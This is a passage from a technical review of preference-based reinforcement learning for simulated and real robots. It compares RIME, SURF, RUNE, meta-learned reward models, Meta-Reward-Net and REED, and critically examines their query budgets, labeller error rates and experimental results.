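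*TREND* (2025) adds a few expert demonstrations to the training. According to Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, its three reward networks each select answers that look correct to train the others, and the method stayed robust with up to 40% wrong answers. Because the networks start out different, a network is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, but TREND needs demonstrations, which PEBBLE did not. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) presents a method that doesn't try to decide which answers are false. It criticises earlier methods for needing either prior knowledge of correct preferences or additional training, and criticises blending pairs of labels because one false answer can then contaminate others. The point about additional training hardly applies to RIME, whose filter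 is just a threshold on the reward model's own loss.

### Errors that depend on the clips

RIME's main tests used the Mistake teacher, whose errors are equally likely on every pair. Li and colleagues tested RIME with teachers whose errors depend on the clips' content. One errs more often when the two clips are similar, and another when the robot's motors work much harder in one clip than in the other, since violent movement can look unstable. A third, the margin teacher, gives wrong answers on exactly the pairs whose two clips get the closest scores from the reward model. Others combine these rules. Li and colleagues set each teacher's overall error rate, from 10% to 40%, so that they could compare it with random errors at the same rate.

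The margin teacher shows how such errors get through the filter. If the model predicts a 55% chance that the teacher will prefer the first of two clips and the teacher wrongly picks the second, the loss is 0.80. RIME would keep this answer because the loss is below the Walker's final threshold of 0.97. A random error on a pair that the model predicts with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, so RIME drops it.

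At an error rate of 10%, RIME scored lower with clip-dependent errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons on the three locomotion tasks, and in all 15 on three Meta-world tasks. The pattern was weaker at higher error rates, although on Cheetah with 40% errors, RIME scored 309 with random errors, 2 with the margin teacher and 0 with a teacher that combined margin and similarity. On Walker at the same error rate, RIME scored higher when the errors fell on similar clips (360) than when they were random (120), probably because similar clips earn similar rewards and confusing them does little harm.

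The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because each task had only one set of five runs with random errors at each rate, and all the new teachers were compared with that set. If those five runs happened to go well, every new teacher would look harmful. The margin teacher is also harsher than a person would be, because a person who can't tell two clips apart guesses and is right about half the time, while this teacher is always wrong about such clips. Its errors also depend on the reward model's uncertainty, which a person can't see.

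Li and colleagues say that methods without a filter outperformed RIME in most settings. Their final returns support this for Cheetah, where plain PEBBLE beat RIME in 18 of 28 settings with clip-dependent errors, but not for Walker or Quadruped, where it won in only 8 and 4 of those settings. A filter built for random errors is evidently not a safe default, although it was usually better than no filter on Walker and Quadruped.

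Li and colleagues also tested a remedy for errors on similar clips, using the Walker. Dropping the most similar pairs consistently beat RIME when the program was given the error rate. When it wasn't, keeping only the half of the answers least likely to be wrong still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions assume that the kind of mistake the labeller makes is known, which Li and colleagues call a strict assumption. They did not study human labellers, and they leave the question of how often people make such errors to future work.

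### How often people disagree with the written reward

Cheng and colleagues measured the errors of real labellers in a small experiment. Five students with no background in robotics taught the one-legged Hopper to do backflips, knowing only that this was the goal. Each student trained one robot with RIME and one with PEBBLE, using 100 answers per robot. The program shuffled the clips so the students couldn't tell which robot they were judging. Labelling took about 5 minutes, or 20 with waiting time. RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE, and Hopper learned to do consecutive backflips with it.

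The students' answers contradicted the hand-written backflip reward from 2017 in nearly 40% of cases, compared with 10% for B-Pref's Mistake teacher and 5% to 10% for the 2018 Atari contractors. Not all of these answers were mistakes. The hand-written reward had already produced a less elegant backflip than comparisons did, so the students may sometimes have been right to disagree with it. They also can't have erred at random as the simulated teachers do, because 100 answers would then hardly have been enough. In simulation, RIME had failed on Cheetah even with 10,000 answers at the same error rate. More likely, many of the disagreements were about nearly equal pairs.

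Other labellers disagreed with the written reward even more often. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time in two existing datasets for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The paper treats this as noise, and shows that all the tested methods performed worse on Quadruped tasks when the share of randomly flipped labels approached 50%.

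A labeller who answered at random would disagree with the reward only about half the time. A rate of 60%, if it isn't a fluke of a small sample, means that people were judging the pen by something the written reward omits or even penalises. Flipping labels at random can't reproduce that kind of disagreement, and a filter can't correct it, since the answers may be consistent with one another. The rate also doesn't show whether the labels or the reward came closer to what people wanted from the hand.

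## 2022: SURF learns from unlabelled clips

In 2022 Jongjin Park and colleagues, from KAIST in South Korea, Berkeley and two other institutions, introduced *SURF*, which uses the reward model to supply extra answers. It keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase, relabelling and SAC, but changes how the reward model learns. Two years later, RIME used its reward model to select which answers to discard.

Preference-based training produces far more clips than labels. A teacher who answers 100 queries sees 200 clips. After 100,000 steps in the Control Suite, the replay buffer holds 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and a 60-step clip can start at any of 941 points in each episode. That makes 94,100 overlapping clips and about 4.4 billion pairs, nearly all of them unlabelled. Image recognition researchers, who also have far more pictures than labels, had already developed semi-supervised learning, which trains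 a network on labelled and unlabelled examples together. Park and colleagues adapted it to comparisons and added a way to get more training examples from each of the teacher's answers.

### Labels from the reward model

SURF borrows a technique called pseudo-labelling. At each training step, the program draws a batch of pairs of clips that the teacher has compared, and four times as many pairs that the teacher has never seen. The reward model predicts the teacher's choice for each unseen pair. If it gives one of the clips a probability above a threshold $\tau$, the program treats the prediction as an answer. Otherwise it leaves the pair out of that step, which is why the unseen batch has to be larger.

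For one labelled pair and one unlabelled pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\sigma_l^0, \sigma_l^1, y) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\sigma_u^0, \sigma_u^1, \hat y) \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat P > \tau\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the teacher's answer, $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label, and $\hat P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the clip it ranks higher. The last factor is 1 if this probability exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the pseudo-labels count, and Park and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments.

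They set the threshold at 0.99 for most tasks, and at 0.999 for Cheetah running and two of the Meta-world tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a threshold sets a minimum for the gap $\Delta$ between the summed scores of the two clips:

$$\Delta > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

A confidence threshold of 0.99 requires a gap of at least 4.6 between the two clips' total scores, and a threshold of 0.999 requires at least 6.9. Over 50 steps, that is an average difference of about 0.09 or 0.14 per step. Each step's score can range from −1 to 1, so a steady difference of about 5% of that range is enough to reach 99% confidence.

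The threshold also gets easier to pass during training, because labels from a teacher who never errs keep pushing the scores apart. A pair that fell short early on may therefore qualify later, even if the teacher has given no new labels for that kind of behaviour.

A pseudo-label adds no information about the teacher's wishes beyond the teacher's real answers, but it can help to choose among reward functions. A hundred answers are compatible with many reward functions, including some that score most of the robot's ordinary behaviour almost equally. Training on pseudo-labels favours functions that separate ordinary clips clearly, which gives the policy better guidance on how to improve. Each pseudo-label has only a slight effect: when the model gives it a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the scores has a magnitude of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a teacher's answer that the model gave a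 probability of 0.5.

### More examples from each answer

The other half of SURF is temporal cropping. After the teacher compares two 60-step clips, the program trains the reward model on shorter pieces of them, keeping the teacher's answer. For each pair, it picks one random length between 45 and 55 steps and a separate random starting point in each clip. Park and colleagues reason that a person who prefers one clip to another would usually still prefer it if both were slightly shorter or started slightly later.

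Both pieces must have the same length because the reward model adds up scores over steps. If one piece had 55 steps and the other 45, the longer one's total would be higher or lower simply because it included ten more scores.

A 50-step piece can start at any of 11 points in a 60-step clip, so one labelled pair yields 11 × 11, or 121, different pairs at that length and 1,441 over all eleven lengths. These pairs overlap heavily and provide far less information than 1,441 separate answers would, but they do stop the reward model from fitting an answer through some accident of a single frame. If the clip that the teacher preferred happens to begin with an oddly bent knee, a network could fit the answer by giving a high score to bent knees, but it would then predict badly on all the pieces that start after that frame.

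SURF also crops the unlabelled pairs after the reward model has labelled the full clips, which makes the pseudo-labels more useful. If the scores of the full clips differ by 5 points, the model already gives the preferred clip a probability of more than 99%, so training on that pair changes the model little. The scores of the cropped clips may differ by only 2 points, which gives a probability of 88%. The gradient with respect to the score difference then has a size of 0.12 instead of 0.007, and the update makes the model score the cropped clips more consistently with the full ones.

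### When cropping reverses the right answer

Cropping can make the teacher's label wrong if it removes the part of a clip that determined the choice. Suppose the gripper in clip A wanders for 50 steps, earning a true reward of 0.3 per step, then takes hold of a drawer handle and earns 1 per step for the last ten, for a total of 25. In clip B, the gripper hovers near the handle for all 60 steps and earns 0.4 per step, for a total of 24. The teacher chooses A because its total is higher.

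Any 50-step piece of B is worth 20. The first 50 steps of A are worth 15, so B should be preferred for that pair, but the program still trains the reward model to prefer A. The piece of A gains 0.7 for each step later it starts, so it is worth more than B's only if it starts at least eight steps in. The label is therefore wrong for 8 of the 11 starting points.

This happens only when the two clips are close. A crop removes at most 15 steps from each clip, too few to reverse a large lead that is spread over the whole clip. But SURF chooses its queries by ensemble disagreement, and pairs on which the networks disagree are often close, so the labelled pairs probably include more of these cases than a random sample would. The problem is also more likely in manipulation than in walking, because a stride looks much the same wherever the clip starts, while a grasp happens at one moment. People who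 judge a clip mainly by how it ends, like B-Pref's Myopic teacher, would add to the problem.

### Results on arms, legs and images

Park and colleagues ran each experiment five times. A scripted teacher, rather than human labellers, answered all the queries. The commands in *SURF*'s published code set the teacher to make no mistakes, skip no queries and declare no ties.

The SURF paper tests the method on six Meta-world tasks: hammering a nail, opening a door, a drawer and a window, pressing a button, and sweeping a ball into a hole. With equal budgets of 400 to 10,000 queries, SURF clearly beat PEBBLE on all six tasks, and on four of them it matched SAC trained on the true reward. The gap was most striking on Window Open, where SURF reached a success rate of about 100% with 400 queries and PEBBLE reached about 50%.

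Park and colleagues also tested SURF on three locomotion tasks, Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with budgets of 100 or 1,000 queries, and it again improved substantially on PEBBLE. At the speed of the contractors in 2017, 1,000 queries would take between 50 and 83 minutes. Park and colleagues write that such budgets take a person only a few minutes, which is true of 100 queries but not of 1,000.

| Task | Queries | Human time at 3 to 5 seconds each | Outcome for SURF |
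|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100 | 5 to 8 minutes | Well ahead of PEBBLE |
| Walker, from images | 200 | 10 to 17 minutes | Close to training on the true reward |
| Window Open | 400 | 20 to 33 minutes | Matches SAC on the true reward |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 8 to 14 hours | Well ahead of PEBBLE |

In the image experiments, the robot had to learn from pictures of 84 by 84 pixels instead of its joint angles and speeds, which is closer to the situation of a physical robot with a camera. Park and colleagues replaced SAC with DrQ-v2, an off-policy algorithm designed for images, and built both PEBBLE and SURF on it. SURF did significantly better than PEBBLE on the same three bodies.

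SURF used different settings for these tests, though. It drew as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, instead of four times as many. For Walker and Quadruped, it also cut the weight of the pseudo-labels to a tenth and cropped only 2 to 6 steps from clips of 54. These cautious settings suggest that pseudo-labels were less reliable when the reward model worked from pixels, which would be unsurprising with so few real labels to learn from.

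### Did PEBBLE need six times as many queries?

Park and colleagues also claim that PEBBLE needs about six times as many queries as SURF to solve Window Open. They compare the 400 queries they used with the 2,500 Lee and colleagues had used a year earlier. These counts aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues used 10-step clips in Meta-world, while SURF used 60-step clips.

Each query contained two clips. PEBBLE's 2,500 queries covered 50,000 steps of behaviour in total, and SURF's 400 queries covered 48,000, so SURF reduced the amount of footage the teacher had to judge by 4%.

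Total footage isn't a good measure of human effort either. In the 2017 experiments, cutting clips below a second or two hardly reduced the time people took to answer, so 400 comparisons of longer clips would probably be much less work than 2,500 of very short ones. But PEBBLE can use longer clips too, so the saving may come as much from asking about more behaviour at once as from pseudo-labels and cropping. Comparing results across two papers can't separate these causes, and the earlier PEBBLE experiments also chose queries by entropy instead of ensemble disagreement.

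The most relevant comparison gave both methods 400 queries. PEBBLE used 50-step clips, so its teacher judged 40,000 steps. SURF's teacher judged 20% more, which is unlikely to explain why SURF succeeded in nearly all attempts and PEBBLE in only half. PEBBLE's low success rate is also consistent with the later results of Cao and colleagues, who used about 500 queries.

Some of SURF's advantage could also come from training its reward model for longer. In the published commands for Hammer, a setting named "reward_update", which appears to control how long the reward model trains after each feedback session, is 10 for PEBBLE and 20 for SURF. For Walker it is 50 and 1,000. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two methods run different training programs that may count updates differently. Longer training might not have helped PEBBLE, since with only 100 labels and no cropping it would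 mostly have memorised them.

A fairer estimate of the saving would come from giving PEBBLE more queries of the same length until it caught up with SURF. Park and colleagues did something close to this on the Walker, testing both methods with 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries. SURF did better at every number of queries, and its lead was largest at 50 and 100. This is expected, because pseudo-labels and crops substitute for real answers and matter less as real answers accumulate.

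### Which parts do the work

On the Walker with 100 queries, pseudo-labels alone made PEBBLE learn much faster and reach a higher final score. Adding cropping improved it further, and cropping also helped without pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues found the same pattern on Window Open with 400 queries and on Hammer with 10,000. The gains on Hammer show that the two techniques can help even when labels aren't extremely scarce.

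Park and colleagues compared cropping with two other ways to make new training examples from old ones, which other researchers had developed for training policies. One multiplies all the robot's readings in a clip by the same random number between 0.8 and 1.2, and the other adds random noise to them. On the Walker, scaling improved PEBBLE, but less than cropping did, and adding noise made it worse. Combining either method with cropping brought no further gain.

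The difference makes sense because a cropped clip still shows something the robot really did, while scaling or adding noise produces joint angles and speeds that may not belong together. Even a small change in torso angle can separate a standing robot from one that is about to fall.

Park and colleagues also varied the amount of cropping, letting the length of a piece differ from the middle value by up to 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. All four settings beat PEBBLE without cropping. A limit of 20 did slightly worse than a limit of 10, perhaps because more of the labels no longer fitted the pieces.

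On the Walker, the method was not very sensitive to its other settings. Performance fell slightly with seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the unlabelled data. Confidence thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 all worked better than 0.95, a usual value in image recognition. They suggest this is because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. An image classifier may have to choose among a thousand classes, but a reward model starts from even odds between two clips and reaches 95% confidence when their predicted total rewards differ by 2.9, or about 0.05 per step over 60 steps.

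The weight of the pseudo-labels made the most difference, and Park and colleagues think that tuning it could improve their results. Tuning is harder outside a benchmark. They could see the true return of every run, but someone teaching a robot a task without a written reward has no such score, and would have to judge by eye whether a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 worked better.

### How confident mistakes can grow

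Suppose a few early answers lead the reward model to overestimate the reward for leaning forward by 0.1 per step. Over 60 steps, this adds up to 6 points. If two clips are otherwise equal, the model assigns a 99.8% probability to the teacher choosing the leaning robot, so the pair passes the 0.99 threshold and becomes a training example. Training on it widens the gap a little. Pairs in which the robot leans less may then pass the threshold too, and the policy meanwhile learns to lean.

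One real answer could undo much of this. If the teacher sees such a pair and picks the upright robot, that answer shifts the scores about 400 times as strongly as the pseudo-label does. But the teacher may never see the pair, because choosing queries by ensemble disagreement misses it if all three networks have learned the same mistake. Pseudo-labels therefore reinforce the predictions that the teacher is least likely to correct.

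Two features of the method can limit the damage, though neither is guaranteed to. The program predicts the pseudo-labels afresh at every training step, so a wrong one disappears once the reward model's prediction changes. And a policy that leans further and further will eventually fall over in ways that the networks weren't trained on, where their predictions may differ.

*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a related weakness, which it calls the similarity trap. Semi-supervised methods often assume that two nearly identical examples deserve the same label, but this can fail badly for comparisons. In the paper's example, a person prefers a car that drives straight to one that drives crookedly but safely. A third car drives exactly like the first except that, at one moment, it doesn't avoid a pedestrian. The person prefers the crooked driver to this car, so the label flips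 even though the two comparisons are nearly identical.

SURF can have this problem when cropping removes the moment with the pedestrian but keeps the label. The problem is worse because SURF limits every score to between −1 and 1, so one fatal step can lower a clip's total by at most 2 points relative to its rival. If the reckless car scores just 0.04 more than the crooked one on each of the other 59 steps, its total is still higher. To rank the accident correctly, the reward model would have to score good and bad steering almost equally.

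Kang and colleagues also describe a "rich get richer" effect. Pairs that differ in obvious ways soon get confident labels, which grow more confident with further training, while pairs that differ by one small but decisive error stay uncertain. SURF's threshold excludes these uncertain pairs, so it avoids training on wrong labels for them, but all the extra examples come from easy comparisons.

### SURF in other people's experiments

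Kang and colleagues ran the most informative test of SURF outside its developers' own work. They added four semi-supervised techniques to PEBBLE, one of them the pseudo-labelling that SURF uses. The other three, in different ways, train the reward model to give the same prediction when each of the robot's readings changes by up to half a percent. However, Kang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they ran each experiment only three times, again with a scripted teacher.

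On two- and four-legged walking tasks, all four techniques improved on PEBBLE, and the three that enforce consistency did at least as well as pseudo-labelling. Those three performed poorly on manipulation tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute this to similar movements having different outcomes, since a slightly different grip can decide whether an arm opens a window. Pseudo-labelling with a high threshold doesn't enforce consistency, and it seems to have been the safer choice.

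Kang and colleagues' own method adds a correction that takes the label from one random pair, attaches it to an unrelated pair and trains the model to predict that label badly, which pushes its predictions towards certainty. The method matched or beat the complete SURF on manipulation tasks, but the correction made performance worse on walking tasks. The version they compared with SURF kept SURF's temporal cropping, so they evidently found cropping useful despite their objection to treating similar clips alike.

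Wrong answers are in principle a greater danger to SURF than to PEBBLE, because the reward model learns from them and then passes its errors on to the unlabelled pairs. When Kang and colleagues made the Walker's teacher less reliable, PEBBLE could be unstable with or without pseudo-labels, while their own method held up better. Cheng and colleagues found that some methods that build on PEBBLE to save queries equalled or beat it when few answers were wrong, but became ineffective as the error rate rose. PEBBLE was the most robust method after RIME. Li and colleagues also compared RIME with SURF and other methods that lack a noise filter.

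Other researchers have used parts of SURF or built on it. *ICPL* (2024), which applies large language models to preference learning, uses a baseline version of SURF that keeps the pseudo-labels but omits the cropping, so its results aren't evidence for or against the complete method. Cao and colleagues built a version of their residual reward method on SURF instead of PEBBLE and compared it with SURF alone. Substituting SURF for PEBBLE is easy because SURF replaces only the step in which the reward model learns.

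SURF has not become a standard baseline as PEBBLE has. *SENIOR* (2025) compares a new method with five others on Meta-world, and *PB²* (2025) uses four established preference-learning methods as baselines. Both include PEBBLE and leave out SURF. The two papers study which clips to show and how the robot should explore, and SURF changes neither.

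## 2022 to 2023: exploration, earlier tasks and better-trained reward models

SURF makes better use of a teacher's answers by also training the reward model on clips the teacher never saw. Researchers proposed four other additions to PEBBLE in 2022. One uses disagreement among the reward networks to guide exploration, and another uses answers from tasks the robot has already learned. A third uses the critic to help train the reward model, and the fourth does so with a model of how actions change what the robot observes. Scripted teachers supplied nearly all the answers in the experiments.

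### A bonus for uncertain behaviour

PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before the teacher answers any queries, so it can't take the answers into account. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept this phase and added a bonus that continues into task training and depends on the teacher's answers. Their method, RUNE, rewards the robot slightly for behaviour on which the three reward networks disagree:

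$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three networks' scores, and $t$ counts training steps. The networks are trained on the same answers but start from different random weights, so their scores tend to be similar for behaviour the teacher has judged and to differ for the rest. The bonus encourages the robot to try behaviour with few labels, some of which then appears in the next set of clips. If one network overrates a movement, the teacher is therefore more likely to see that movement and correct the score.

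The weight $\beta_0$ is only 0.05. If the networks score a step 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the bonus is 0.016. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so the bonus can hardly exceed 0.05 per step. The bonus matters mostly when the robot chooses between behaviours with similar predicted rewards.

The bonus also decays over time, and Liang and colleagues tried decay rates $\rho$ of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve it about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps. At the fastest rate, less than 1% of the bonus is left after 5,000 steps, while at the slowest, 37% is left after 100,000. They tuned these settings and reported the best results.

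The table shows success rates at the end of training on six Meta-world tasks, using the smaller of the two budgets tested for each task.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

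With twice as many queries, RUNE and PEBBLE tied on the door-opening and door-closing tasks, and RUNE stayed ahead on the other four. Each figure comes from only five runs. PEBBLE's 80% on Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so that gap may be due to a single run.

Liang and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with three other exploration bonuses during task training. One rewarded unfamiliar states, and the other two rewarded steps whose outcome was hard to predict. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped most. RUNE is also simpler than the two prediction-based bonuses because it uses the reward networks PEBBLE already has. When they cut the queries per session from 50 to 10 on Window Close, PEBBLE's final success rate fell sharply but RUNE's did not.

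### A reward model trained on earlier tasks

PEBBLE's reward networks start from random weights for every new task, even if the robot has already learned to open a drawer and the new task is to open a door. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University instead started with networks trained on earlier tasks.

They used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a little training can adapt to any of the earlier tasks. If $\psi$ stands for the weights of the reward network and $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the labelled pairs from task $i$, each update is

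$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\, \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\; \mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The inner expression takes one training step on the answers for task $i$. The program then measures how well the adjusted network predicts the answers for that task, and changes the starting weights so that the adjusted networks would do better.

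Suppose two of the earlier tasks are opening and closing the same drawer. In ordinary training on both sets of answers, one set would raise the score for pulling the handle and the other would lower it, leaving it near zero. With MAML, the starting score can be poor as long as one training step on either task's answers corrects it. The starting weights can still encode what both tasks share, such as the need to bring the hand to the handle.

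On a new task, the teacher answers a few queries every 5,000 steps. After each round of queries, the program resets the reward networks to their pre-trained weights and adapts them again to all the answers collected so far. To test whether the reset matters, Hejna and Sadigh ran a version that started from the same weights but kept training them, as PEBBLE does. This version generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. MAML prepares the weights for a short adaptation from one starting point, and continued training moves the network away from that point.

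### How large is the saving?

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten Meta-world tasks and tested on six others. For each new task, they used one-twentieth of the largest query budget for it in the PEBBLE paper, which came to 200 queries for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Their method succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, and it eventually matched SAC trained with the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the same budgets. With half as many queries, their method did nearly as well on three of the tasks.

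The factor of 20 probably overstates the saving, because PEBBLE doesn't always need its largest budget. That budget would be 4,000 queries for Door Close, but in tests by Liang and colleagues, PEBBLE solved the task in every run with 1,000. On Window Close, where the largest budget was also 4,000, it reached 94% with 1,000. Against those results, the saving is closer to a factor of five. The comparison is rough, since Liang and colleagues used 50-step clips and Hejna and Sadigh used 25-step clips. Hejna and Sadigh also left out PEBBLE's exploration phase for every method, because they found it helped little in manipulation tasks.

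Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations with different object positions, and the program labelled 6,000 pairs for each variation, or 1.5 million pairs in all. Even if the factor of 20 is right, that is about 16 times the number of queries saved on the six new tasks together. At 3 to 5 seconds per pair, a person would need 1,250 to 2,083 hours to label all 1.5 million pairs.

A scripted teacher answered the preference queries for the earlier tasks without human labelling, but only because every one of those tasks already had a written reward. The clips came from 13,000 simulated episodes, many produced by controllers that could already do the tasks. Hejna and Sadigh suggest replacing the written rewards by treating clips from a task's own policy as better than clips from policies for other tasks, but they didn't use such labels in their experiments.

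The method also works for movement tasks, where the goal can be a speed instead of a position. Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained a reward model on a Cheetah running at ten different speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, then adapted it to a speed they had left out, 1.5. About 100 queries were enough, while PEBBLE did not come close to the same performance with 1,000. This was an easy case, however, because the new speed lay in the middle of the old ones. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that for a task very unlike the earlier ones, training a reward model from scratch would probably work better than adapting the old one.

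### Trials with people and a Franka arm

Small query budgets let Hejna and Sadigh replace the scripted teacher with human users, who found many of the queries impossible to answer. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement often produced two clips of an arm in almost the same position. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip queries, chose more pairs at random and trained the policy for longer between sessions.

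One expert user then trained robots on four tasks, twice with each method. The budgets were 36 queries for moving a point to a target, 48 for reaching with a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. With PEBBLE, the robot never learned to close the window. It made more progress on closing the door, which it could do by slamming its arm into it. Pre-training seems to have hurt performance on the door task because it encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first.

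In the window and door tasks, the user skipped fewer queries with the pre-trained reward model, and the answers agreed with the hidden reward more often. The pre-trained model got the robot to handle objects early, so the clips differed in ways a person could see. One late window query compared a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's query at the same stage of training showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. A better reward model can therefore make a person's later answers more accurate, a benefit that tests with an error-free teacher can't measure.

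Three other users repeated the reaching task. All four users got better results with pre-training. Performance began to decline when a user's answers agreed with the written reward less than 75% of the time.

Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation using answers from a scripted teacher rather than a human, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. They then transferred the policies to a physical Franka Panda arm, without further training, and measured how far the hand or the block ended up from the goal.

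| Task and goal | Pre-trained reward | PEBBLE | Distance that counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Pre-training roughly halved the error for reaching and reduced it for pushing. But the average error was larger than the success threshold in all four cases, and the block was only 5 cm wide. Some of this error comes from moving out of simulation and some from the cameras that located the block. The trials show that the advantage over PEBBLE remained on a real arm, but they are little evidence that people can teach such an arm from a few answers.

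### Training the reward through the critic

Unlike PEBBLE, *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) checks whether the critic trained on the learned rewards agrees with the teacher's answers, and it uses this check to train the reward model.

The critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ can itself predict an answer. Liu and colleagues put its estimates for the first step of each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula:

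$$P_\theta[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_0, a^0_0)}{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_0, a^0_0) + \exp Q_\theta(s^1_0, a^1_0)}$$

If the critic values the first steps of two clips at 40 and 41 but the teacher chooses the first clip, the cross-entropy loss is high. The critic has to learn from the rewards, so the program can't adjust it directly to reduce this loss. Instead, the program computes which rewards would have produced a better critic.

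To find out, the program makes a copy of the critic and trains it for one step on the current rewards:

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta J_Q(\theta, \psi)$$

where $J_Q$ is SAC's usual critic loss and $\psi$ again stands for the weights of the reward network. It then measures the copy's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}$ on the labelled pairs and traces that loss back through the training step to the rewards:

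$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\, \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}(\hat\theta(\psi))$$

For each stored step in the batch, the gradient shows whether a slightly higher reward would have moved the critic toward the teacher's answers or away from them. For example, if a higher reward for touching a drawer handle raises the critic's estimates more for the preferred clips than for the rejected ones, the update raises that reward, even if the step never appeared in a labelled clip. The program then discards the copy and trains the real critic and the policy on the new rewards. It makes this extra update once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, and also continues to fit the reward model to the answers as usual.

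The check is imperfect because the teacher judges what happened in a clip, while the critic estimates the total discounted reward from the clip's first step onward if the robot acts on its current policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, only about 40% of that total falls within the first 50 steps. The critic would also give the same estimate for two clips that begin with the same observation and action but end differently.

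Liu and colleagues compared Meta-Reward-Net with PEBBLE and SURF on nine tasks, running each method ten times. All three methods received the same number of queries on a given task, from 100 for Walker, Cheetah, Button Press and Window Open to 10,000 for Hammer. Meta-Reward-Net outperformed the other two, by a wide margin in the manipulation tasks. SURF did about as well as PEBBLE on the three locomotion tasks, although SURF's developers had reported a substantial improvement. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 2,000 on Walker and Door Open, the gaps between the methods narrowed.

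They also compared the critics' estimates with the true returns. On Walker, the mean squared error was 0.12 for PEBBLE, 0.11 for SURF, 0.10 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.07 for SAC trained on the true reward. On Door Open, the errors were 0.52, 0.60, 0.48 and 0.45, respectively. The order supports their explanation that the gains come from a more accurate critic, but the differences between the three preference-based methods are no larger than the variation between runs.

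Researchers are still developing this two-level approach. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), the inner problem is training the policy itself, and the outer problem is finding a reward that predicts preferences between clips from the resulting policy. The preference experiments again used a scripted teacher, with 500 queries per run.

### Learning what an action will do

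A PEBBLE reward network scores each step using only the current observation and action. If a robot can press a button by approaching from the left or from the right, the network has to learn separately from the labels that each movement deserves a high score. People probably judge the outcome rather than the exact movement, and the robot's experience already contains the outcomes.

Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics (REED) uses that experience. It first appeared in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues later compared it with SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024).

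REED also trains the reward network to predict an encoding of the next observation. The network first encodes the current observation and action as a vector, $z$. One linear layer uses $z$ to make this prediction, and another uses it to compute the reward. Because a linear layer can do little by itself, $z$ has to contain most of the information about what the action will do. Actions with similar outcomes then tend to have similar encodings, so a label for one also affects the rewards predicted for the others.

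The program trains on this prediction task before each feedback session, using every step in the replay buffer. If a teacher has compared 50 pairs of 50-step clips after 100,000 steps of practice, the labels cover at most 5,000 steps, while the prediction task can use all 100,000.

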